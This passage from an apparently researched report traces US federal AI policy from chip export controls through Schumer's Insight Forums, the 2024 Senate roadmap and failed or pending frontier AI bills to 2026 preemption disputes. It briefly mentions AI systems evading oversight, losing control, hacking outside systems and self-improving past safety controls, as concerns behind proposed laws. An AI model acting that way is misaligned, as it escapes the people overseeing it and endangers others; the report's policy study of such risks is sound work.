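Officials justified the rules largely on military grounds. They said China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve military planning, and to conduct surveillance. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States needed to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The National Security Commission had expressed the same concern about rival governments in its report the year before. The rules did not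 limit what an American company could train at home or require it to report the results to the government.

The export controls are therefore strong evidence that the executive branch could act quickly on an AI problem it cared about, even at considerable cost to a major American company. That counts against blaming Congress for the lack of any executive action on catastrophic risk from American models before 2023. But the comparison is not quite fair to officials, because Congress had written the 2018 act for exactly this kind of restriction, while no statute dealt specifically with the safety of AI models. To require reports from domestic developers, officials had to use a law written for other purposes, and in 2023 they chose the Defense Production Act.

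## Schumer's AI Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

On June 21, 2023, less than seven months after the release of ChatGPT, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer set out his plan for AI legislation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He warned of job losses, misinformation, new weapons and "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" (CSIS 2023). He said Congress was in many ways "starting from scratch" and that even experts were not sure which questions it should be asking.

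### The SAFE framework and the case for forums

Schumer began with a set of principles, which he called the SAFE Innovation framework. Innovation was to be the "North Star" of AI policy. The letters of SAFE stood for four things that he thought people would need to see before they trusted the technology:

- Security, which covered both the misuse of AI by foreign adversaries or domestic groups and the protection of workers' jobs.
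- Accountability for companies that use AI to exploit vulnerable people, discriminate in hiring, or take the work of writers and artists without payment.
- Foundations, meaning democratic ones. Schumer was especially worried about faked images and chatbots in the 2024 elections.
- Explainability, so that a user can find out why a system gave one answer and not another.

Schumer's SAFE framework had no separate category for catastrophic risk. He came closest to addressing it under security, where he warned that the dangers of AI in hostile hands "could be extreme". He spent more of that part of the speech on truckers, factory workers and programmers who might lose their jobs.

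The second half of Schumer's plan was a new way of consulting experts. He thought hearings were essential but not enough, because they were too slow and scattered. In a hearing, witnesses read out statements, and then each senator has five minutes to ask about something different. He argued that by the time Congress acted on what it learned that way, AI would have "evolved into something new". He wanted developers, scientists, union leaders, civil rights advocates and skeptics to argue around a table and do "years of work in a matter of months". The subjects he listed for these meetings included "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

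Under Schumer's plan, committee chairs would still write the bills, and he had asked each of them to look for common ground with the committee's senior Republican. The forums therefore added a stage before the usual ones. They might help senators agree on what to put in a bill, but any bill would still face every veto point afterward.

Schumer hosted the forums with Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republican senators, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. Over the summer they held three briefings for their colleagues, including the first classified briefing on AI for all senators. Schumer said they would work toward "comprehensive legislation" but warned that success was not guaranteed.

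### Nine forums in twelve weeks

The table uses the guest lists and attendance notes in Miller's tracker. From the fifth forum on, the senator counts exclude the four hosts.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Senators recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening session on AI in general | 22 | More than 65 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 | No full count |
| 3 | November 1 | The workforce | 15 | No count |
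| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as health care and lending | 16 | No count |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 across forums 5 and 6 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | 11 across forums 5 and 6 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 | 5 |
| 8 | December 6 | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 2 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 | 5 |

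The guests add up to 165, which matches the figure in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). A few people came twice, so the number of different guests was slightly lower. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, attended the first and last forums.

At the first and most famous forum, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman sat down with union and civil rights leaders. About two-thirds of the Senate listened but could not ask questions. Schumer asked the guests whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every one of them raised a hand. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to work through existing bodies such as NIST. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told reporters she had expected "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot. Several other senators feared that the process would lead nowhere.

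Attendance then fell sharply. Schumer later said more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum. Since over 65 had attended the first, few can have come only to a later one. But Miller's lists for the later sessions are probably incomplete. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh, told Lazzaro he saw about 80 congressional staffers taking notes and many senators dropping in to listen. Staff do much of the work on bills, so the forums may have mattered more than one would expect from the number of senators who attended.

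President Biden signed his executive order six days after the second forum and more than five weeks before the forum on catastrophic risk. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who spoke at the fourth forum two days after the signing, told Miller that the order had not affected the discussion "at all".

### The "doomsday" forum

The eighth forum took place on the morning of December 6. The first hour was for long-term risks and the second for solutions. In his opening remarks, which his office published as *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer recalled the March letter calling for a pause in AI development. He asked whether AI might surpass the smartest humans or make it easier to create "a deadly novel pathogen". He also asked about the pros and cons of releasing models openly, what might happen as AI systems interact with less and less supervision,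 and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down.

He wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms", without causing panic, and to consider what guardrails, "if any", the country needed. He asked the guests to stop comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. He thought AI was less certain to do good than electricity and, in most uses, less dangerous than nuclear power.

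Schumer then gave each of the 17 guests thirty seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". P(doom) is researchers' slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will turn out disastrously for humanity. One guest called the exercise "kind of surreal", according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The answers varied widely, and some guests declined to give one.

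Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, the institute that had praised the White House report in 2016, was at the alarmed end. He gave Miller a figure in the double digits but said the exact number hardly mattered, because the odds in a coin flip and in Russian roulette were both "unacceptably high". Axios reported before the session that Bourgon had warned in his written statement that developers would soon be able to build systems that outperform people at most tasks, and that they could lose control of those systems without a better technical understanding.

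Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was much more skeptical. One heading in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) reads "Claims That AI Developers Are Playing God Are Misleading". She declined to give a number, but told Miller that she put the danger somewhere near other hypothetical and unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

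Other guests said zero. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told Miller that they "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter", such as AI company employees and investors. Russell was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to discuss extreme risk. He also objected to the question, because he saw doom as "a decision problem" whose outcome would depend on people's choices.

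The session was closed, so outsiders cannot check Russell's remark against a list of answers. People with money at stake also did not always dismiss the danger. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI also attended, and the heads of both companies had signed the May statement on extinction risk. Some skeptics suspected the big developers of exaggerating the danger to win regulations that would hold back smaller rivals, but several guests told Miller that attendees quickly rejected this theory.

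Russell's other argument is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. He told Miller that people are entitled to doubt the risk if they know how to keep control of a very capable system. Nobody at the forum said they knew how, yet many said there was no risk. Many of the guests thought AGI was possible and would arrive "very soon", according to Okezue Bell, president of the youth technology group Fidutam. That weakens the objection, common in 2016, that such systems might be too far off to worry about.

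Bell thought the most contentious question was whether AGI should be the main worry. Many guests argued that dealing with nearer problems, such as discrimination and disinformation, would help prevent larger ones. The Obama White House had reasoned in much the same way seven years earlier. The hosts' summary of the forum includes the guests' argument and reports that they "varied substantially" in how worried they were. The guests mostly agreed on the need for more research and collaboration.

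Apart from the hosts, Miller recorded only two senators, Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. Schumer told reporters afterward that some guests had been less alarmed than he expected, according to Axios. Young said it would be a mistake to sort risks into "doomsday level" and everything else, because there were "many gradations in between", and he wanted a way to measure them, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

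### The national security forum

The guests at the ninth forum, held the same day, agreed much more readily. Eighteen of the 21 were not from civil society groups or unions, and most of those eighteen came from technology and defense companies or had military or intelligence backgrounds. By Miller's count, Schumer mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. Most of the industry guests asked for more government money to develop AI for defense faster, and several wanted the Pentagon to become a better customer.

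Some people dissented. Matthew Biggs, who led an engineers' union, objected to spending billions of dollars on "something that we're not even sure about" without strict oversight. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said that security agencies had raced to deploy AI while enforceable safeguards had "barely taken shape".

Rob Portman, who had sponsored the 2022 act on global catastrophic risk as a senator, was also a guest, but the hosts invited him to the session on national security rather than the one on doomsday scenarios.

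Five senators besides the hosts came to at least part of the ninth forum, compared with two for the eighth. That difference is too small to prove much about the Senate's priorities, but the guests' requests are more revealing. Guests at the ninth forum asked Congress to do things it does every year, such as funding programs and buying equipment. At the eighth, the senators heard several ideas for rules, but no agreement on any of them or even on whether the main danger was real.

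### The May 2024 roadmap

The four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page roadmap covering AI policy as a whole. Its most specific recommendation is for Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which had proposed building up to it from $8 billion in fiscal year 2024. The hosts also wanted emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and that target, and further money for defense. They named bills that would fund some of the research.

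They were more tentative about catastrophic risk. They asked companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They also asked "the relevant committees" to:

- work out when the government should require developers to have a model evaluated before release;
- consider a set of rules based on what AI systems can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks;
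- define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and base a policy on the results;
- decide when, if ever, to restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it;
- consider expert advice on stopping adversaries from using AI to develop biological weapons.

The hosts did not name a bill, a deadline or a responsible committee for any of these. The first two could have led to binding duties on developers, but the hosts left that decision to others. Guests had proposed some rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model and others based on how people use it. The hosts preferred an approach based on capabilities but did not say what a company would have to do.

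The roadmap's AGI recommendation appears under national security, between passages on spies monitoring foreign AI programs and on space debris. The hosts emphasized that nobody agreed on what AGI was or when it would arrive. They asked for an analysis, much as Congress had required an advisory committee in 2020 to report on progress toward AGI. The recommendation went further by also asking for a policy, but congressional committees could ignore it.

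The hosts referred to "potential doomsday scenarios" in the roadmap's introduction and to "catastrophic and existential risks" in their summary of the eighth forum, so Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) was a little harsh in reporting that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks. But the hosts never explained how a disaster might happen, except for biological weapons, and they recommended no rule specifically to prevent one.

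Schumer's ambitions had also changed. On December 6, according to Lazzaro, he still described Congress's task as drafting "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation". *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that by May he was telling an AI conference that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan". In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he handed the work to the committees and said he hoped for new laws by the end of the year.

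Legislation was ready on one subject, AI in elections, which Schumer had called one of his highest priorities the previous November. The Senate Rules Committee was marking up three bills on it the day the roadmap came out.

### The critics and the organizers' replies

Most industry groups welcomed the roadmap, and most civil society groups disliked it. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected their reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Many critics thought technology companies had too much influence. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, called the forums "a dream scenario for the tech industry". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and spoke at the second forum, thought the process "skewed and overbalanced".

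Schumer replied on the Senate floor that the forums "were designed to be balanced", with civil rights, labor and creative leaders sitting beside executives. The guest lists partly support him. After six forums, Miller had counted 108 guests, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. But about 60 percent of the guests at the first forum, the only one most senators attended, were prominent figures from technology companies. Outside the forums, the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, according to figures Roll Call took from OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending.

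Secrecy was another complaint. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended the first forum, said closed sessions for tech giants set a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. The hosts wanted an "unvarnished discussion", and Capps thought the closed format had helped because no senator was performing for television. The hosts published the guests' written statements, but the public could not hear how senators responded to the experts or what most guests said about the probability of doom.

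The most serious charge was that the forums had wasted time. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the research institute AI Now, called them "a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process. According to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), Schumer countered that the roadmap was only meant to inform committees. Committees had been free to work in the meantime, and three Senate committees or subcommittees held AI hearings in the week of the first forum alone. But Schumer had promised something faster than ordinary hearings, and eleven months after his speech he was asking committees to begin work on most of the hard questions.

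The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, worried that leaving the details to committees could delay a law "until it is too late". It wanted audits and licenses for the most advanced general-purpose systems. Most of the critics Miller and Hendrix quoted were more concerned about discrimination, privacy, jobs and corporate power. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, complained that the roadmap focused too much on "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He objected to restricting AI exports and to classifying dangerous systems. The hosts faced pressure from both sides on catastrophic risk, and many groups wanted them to concentrate on other issues.

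### How seriously senators took the risk

The forums are evidence that at least their hosts did not dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe. Schumer put doomsday scenarios on the agenda from the start and asked about pathogens and superintelligence without ridicule. He also asked experts for the probability of catastrophe, whereas Ted Cruz had joked about Skynet. Bourgon was encouraged that senators were "taking things seriously enough" to discuss catastrophe.

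The hosts did not act as if disaster was likely, either. They gave the subject one forum out of nine. When Schumer presented the roadmap to the Senate, the risks he named were bias, job displacement and invasion of privacy. He seems to have thought that catastrophe was a real possibility on which experts were divided, but that other problems were more pressing. This is similar to President Obama's position in 2016, although Schumer gave the subject more time.

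It is harder to say what the rest of the Senate thought. The low turnout at the eighth forum is weak evidence of disbelief. It could reflect a lack of interest, but absent senators may have had other commitments or sent their staff.

The comprehensive legislation Schumer originally sought could have included a bill on catastrophic risk, but the forums did not produce one. The four hosts did introduce an AI bill together in October 2023, mostly to set up studies and a program that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. The elections bills show that a subject could get much further when it had sponsors, a text and a committee ready to vote.

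Gridlock may still have influenced the roadmap before anyone drafted a bill. Two of the four hosts were Republicans, and the roadmap could include only what all four accepted. Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint, complained that the roadmap started where many landmark bills end up, "whittled down by compromise". Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who briefed the senators, told Roll Call that they were unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year. If the hosts expected a strong bill to fail, they had reason to ask for studies instead. But Nelson and Chowdhury were mainly concerned with civil rights and everyday harms. On catastrophic risk, the hosts had a simpler reason for caution, since the experts they had invited disagreed about whether there was a danger to legislate against.

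## The frontier AI bills that never passed

Some senators drafted AI proposals without waiting for Schumer's roadmap, and three of these proposals were bipartisan. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing AI developers but never turned it into a bill. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got a bill through committee, but the Senate never took it up. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young also got a bill through committee, then failed to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass.

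### The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Hawley, of Missouri, was its senior Republican. Between May and September 2023 they held three hearings on how to regulate AI.

On May 16, Sam Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. On July 25, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. On September 12, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported licensing, while Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators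 that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction.

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for binding safety duties, which no witness at Ted Cruz's 2016 AI hearing had done.

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework a few days before the third hearing. It was about a page long and called for:

- an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition;
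- license conditions that included risk management, testing before release and reporting of incidents, with audits by the new body;
- liability for companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harms, enforced by the body and through private lawsuits;
- export controls and other limits to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries;
- more disclosure about how models work, and protections for consumers and children.

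Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework went well beyond the reporting that President Biden ordered in October, because it would have let the government refuse a license. But the senators never introduced it as a bill in the 118th Congress, so there was no text for a committee or the full Senate to vote on. They never had to decide how capable a model had to be before its developer needed a license, who would run the oversight body, or how large the penalties would be.

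Disagreement about licensing probably mattered more at this stage than procedure. Companies were split, and some critics feared that licensing would cost smaller developers too much. The Senate roadmap did not propose a licensing system. Blumenthal and Hawley may also have concluded that a licensing bill could not get 60 votes, in which case the threat of a filibuster was enough to deter them. Senators heard industry doubts about the danger in Dally's testimony, but Blumenthal and Hawley had already published their framework and did not withdraw it afterward.

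In June 2023 they did introduce a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, that covered one part of their plan. Section 230, a 1996 provision, protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Courts had not settled whether it also protects a company from lawsuits over what its own AI writes. The bill would have removed that protection for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

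On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which would have skipped both a committee vote and a debate. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected. Because a single objection defeats such a request, the attempt is weak evidence of how the Senate would have voted. The Commerce Committee could still have taken up the bill, and Schumer could have scheduled a debate, but neither did. Cruz's objection is also weak evidence of his view of catastrophic risk, because the bill would have covered ordinary defamation cases as well as disasters.

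The House removed Speaker Kevin McCarthy on October 3, 2023, and could not pass legislation until it elected Mike Johnson on October 25. The vacancy delayed the House's own work on AI by three weeks at most. It cannot explain why none of the three proposals passed, because Blumenthal and Hawley had no bill on licensing, their liability bill was in the Senate, and the other two pairs had not yet introduced their bills.

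### The Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill

Thune, a South Dakotan who was then the second-ranking Senate Republican, and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted a lighter approach than licensing. On November 15, 2023, they introduced S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. As introduced, the bill sorted AI systems mainly by their use:

- A "high-impact" system helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, health care or something similar. Companies deploying one would have had to send the Commerce Department regular reports about it.
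- A "critical-impact" system does more sensitive work, such as managing critical infrastructure or informing decisions in criminal justice. Companies would have had to assess and manage its risks, and certify for themselves that it met standards approved by the department.
- Large online platforms would have had to tell users when they were seeing content from generative AI.

The Commerce Department could have fined companies that broke these rules. Capability alone would not have made a general-purpose model "critical-impact", so the bill covered AI that might mismanage a power grid but mostly left out chatbots that might help someone design a pathogen.

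The Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, more than eight months after its introduction. Axios reported in December that the committee had struggled to start work on AI bills after the roadmap and had rescheduled a markup several times. After the vote, the Senate left for its August break and spent much of the autumn campaigning. Schumer never brought the bill to the floor, and it expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

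S. 3312 never reached the stage where a senator could filibuster it. Schumer had little floor time in an election year, and the bill competed with measures he considered more urgent, such as bills on AI in elections. Doubt about catastrophic risk probably did not cause its failure, since senators could support rules for hiring software without believing in that risk.

Lack of floor time does not seem to have been the only obstacle. Thune gained control of the Senate's schedule when he became majority leader in January 2025, but twenty months later he and Klobuchar were still negotiating a new bill and had not released its text.

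### The Cantwell–Young bill on the AI Safety Institute

The Future of AI Innovation Act would have placed the fewest demands on companies. Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Young, the Indiana Republican who co-hosted the forums, introduced it in April 2024. It would have established the US AI Safety Institute in law. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside NIST after Biden's order, and its job was to test advanced models and write safety guidance. The institute worked with companies through voluntary agreements, and the bill would have kept that work voluntary. Without a statute, a later administration could close the institute without going through Congress.

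The Commerce Committee also approved this bill in July 2024, and the House science committee approved a similar one in September. According to Axios, the Senate bill had broad bipartisan support and industry backing.

Cruz was the main opponent. Axios reported that he considered the Cantwell–Young bill and several others an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation. At a markup, he proposed replacing the text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and anything similar. No other senator supported his amendment.

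The sponsors' best hope was to add the bill to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. They failed because a few Republican senators, including Cruz, kept opposing it. Schumer said he and Speaker Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation in 2024, but that Senate Republicans abandoned more than a year of work after the November elections. This is only Schumer's account, but Republicans did have a good reason to wait, since they had just won the White House and both chambers of Congress, and Cruz was about to chair the Commerce Committee.

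Young, frustrated, told Axios that "there has never been a person that has offered a substantive objection," although Cruz did object to the bill's purpose. Young also offered to "call it something else", which suggests he saw its association with Biden as the real problem. Later events partly support him, since the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept it open. Young and Cantwell proposed a new bill in 2026, S. 3952, to write the center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

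A small group of senators killed the bill by using the leverage that year-end negotiations give to holdouts, and at least one of them did so because he disliked the policy. Industry wanted the bill, so industry lobbying does not explain its failure. This is the clearest case of gridlock among the three proposals, since the bill had wide support and a clear text and had cleared committee. Even if it had passed, it would not have required developers to do anything.

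### The Romney group's bill on extreme risks

A fourth proposal dealt with catastrophic risk more directly. In April 2024 Mitt Romney (R-Utah) published a framework with Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) for preventing AI from helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. In December the four and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review safeguards on the most powerful models.

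The bill did not advance past introduction. Congress had about two weeks left and Romney was retiring, so no committee could have considered it properly. The sponsors had taken eight months to turn a framework into a bill, a delay that Senate procedure did not cause. Still, the bill is good evidence that senators did not generally dismiss catastrophic risk, because five of them, from both parties, sponsored binding rules to address it.

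### Why counts of failed AI bills differ

The 118th Congress passed four of the 365 AI-related bills its members proposed, or about 1.1 percent, according to a count that used software to sort bills by their wording. According to the analysis, a bill's success depended more on party affiliation and control than on its popularity. Between 1 and 2 percent of all bills in that Congress became law, so AI bills did not do much worse than others.

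Others have arrived at very different numbers.

| Source | Period | What it covers | Bills | Passed or became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 2021–22 | Bills focused on AI or with AI provisions | At least 75 | 6 |
| Software-based count | 2023–24 | AI-related bills | 365 | 4 |
| Congressional Research Service | January 2017 to May 2025 | Bills mentioning AI | Hundreds | Fewer than 30 |
| Khan and colleagues | 2017 to August 2025 | AI bills gathered from Congress's website | 150 | 3 |

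Part of the difference comes from what counts as an AI bill. Some definitions include a thousand-page defense bill with one section on AI, and others do not. The choice of definition affects the number of laws counted even more than the number of bills, because Congress has passed many of its AI provisions inside larger laws. This explains how Harris could find six laws in two years while Khan and colleagues found three in more than eight years.

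Counting by bill number also misclassifies some successes as failures. The original bills for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act did not pass, but versions of both became law as part of defense bills.

Khan and colleagues also calculated an "action rate", the share of bills that either passed or lost a vote. They reported 4.23 percent for AI bills and 6.25 percent for all bills, but the AI figure does not match their own data. They listed 89 bills that stalled in committee, 26 with no action after introduction, 14 that expired, 13 that sat on a calendar, three that passed and one that lost. The four bills that passed or lost make up 2.7 percent of the 150 AI bills, and the six groups add up to only 146. By either figure, almost no AI bills passed or lost a vote, but the comparison with all bills is unreliable.

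*From Proposals to Enactment* also examined which bills stall, using logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how each feature of a bill changes the odds of an outcome. The model had 12 features, including the bill's subject, its chamber, the sponsor's party and whether the bill was bipartisan. Only the number of sponsors stood out. Surprisingly, bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, a result the paper presents as statistically significant.

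There are reasons to doubt the finding on sponsors. Its p-value was 0.027, so a result at least this strong would occur by chance 2.7 percent of the time if sponsors made no difference. But when researchers test 12 unrelated features at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is almost even. Khan and colleagues said they corrected for this with a method that would lower the threshold to about 0.4 percent. Unless the published p-value already includes the correction, the result falls far short of that standard. The safer reading is that the data do not show that bipartisan support either helps or hurts AI bills.

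These counts are of little use for understanding frontier AI legislation, because they give a bill to fund AI education the same weight as a bill to license GPT-4. They also don't distinguish a bill that nobody cared about from one that a single senator blocked.

### Stronger bills in 2025 and 2026

Congress did impose duties on companies over one AI problem. The Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored and President Trump signed in May 2025, requires online platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated fakes. Congress passed no equivalent for frontier models, although the proposals became much tougher.

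Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dropped the licensing body but kept the principle that a developer should not release a powerful model without the government's involvement. The bill would require companies to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying the most advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that do not. The department would evaluate the danger of incidents such as loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley told Roll Call a year later that the Trump administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

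Thune and Klobuchar's new draft changed more. Cruz had joined their talks, and by September 2026 the three were discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation for developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The proposal would also have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court, as Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

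The two senators' 2023 bill would mostly have had companies report on and certify AI for sensitive uses. They were now considering a government veto over new models with Cruz, who had helped block the Safety Institute bill. Cruz wrote that he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Rozen reported that warnings from AI researchers and reports of AI agents hacking outside systems had increased the pressure on Congress.

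On September 10, Gold wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell, by then the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. Stan wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the main fight was over who would run safety tests.

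Scheduling was also a problem. According to Stan, Cruz had canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Rozen noted that the House planned to sit for only one week before the November 3 elections and the Senate for three. John Barrasso, the Republican responsible for counting votes in the Senate, told Roll Call that he did not see an AI agreement ready for a vote and that time was short.

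But some of the most powerful opponents dismissed the threat. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. Speaker Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, adding that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. Such open disbelief is hard to find among congressional leaders in 2023, and it came from people who could stop a bill. Not all Republicans shared it. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina disputed Trump's description of the threat as a hoax, though he wanted companies to take the lead in setting rules.

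In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by two other members of each party, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

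Developers would have to explain how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would also have to say how they respond to safety incidents and manage risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

Obernolte introduced the frontier AI part separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) highlighted its audits and transparency reports. Larger developers face more oversight, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Smaller developers thus avoid the costs that critics of licensing worried about in 2023.

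By autumn 2026 members had several other options to choose from.

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage it had reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Duty of care; government power to block unsafe models | Text unreleased in mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | Public risk plans, independent audits, incident reports | Introduced |
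| Lieu–Moran bill | A "kill switch" for powerful models; Homeland Security could order shutdowns | Introduced |
| Young–Cantwell bill, S. 3952 | Legal basis for NIST's AI center; voluntary testing standards | Introduced |
| Cantwell framework | NIST standards, continuous testing, independent audits | Principles only, published October 7 |

The number of proposals was itself an obstacle. Roll Call reported in mid-September that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support and that neither party had united behind a plan. Senators who cared about catastrophic risk had few proposals to support in 2023, while three years later they had many and were divided among them.

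Cantwell's framework shows how far expectations had moved. In early 2026 she was cosponsoring voluntary testing standards, but by October she wanted government and outside experts to test frontier models continuously, with extra scrutiny for systems that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, but that the details would wait for a bill.

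### The dispute over state laws

The hardest question in 2026 was preemption, or whether a federal law should replace state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by a vote of 99 to 1, with only Senator Tillis voting to keep it. At the time, Congress had no federal rules for frontier AI to replace the state laws.

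States then passed their own frontier AI laws, starting with California in September 2025. California's law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Obernolte and Trahan's draft uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, so the two sides disagreed less about those basic duties than about who should enforce them and whether states could later add more.

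The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data.

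Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called this a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum while AI was changing quickly. ARI had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but did not think it offered enough to justify overriding the states.

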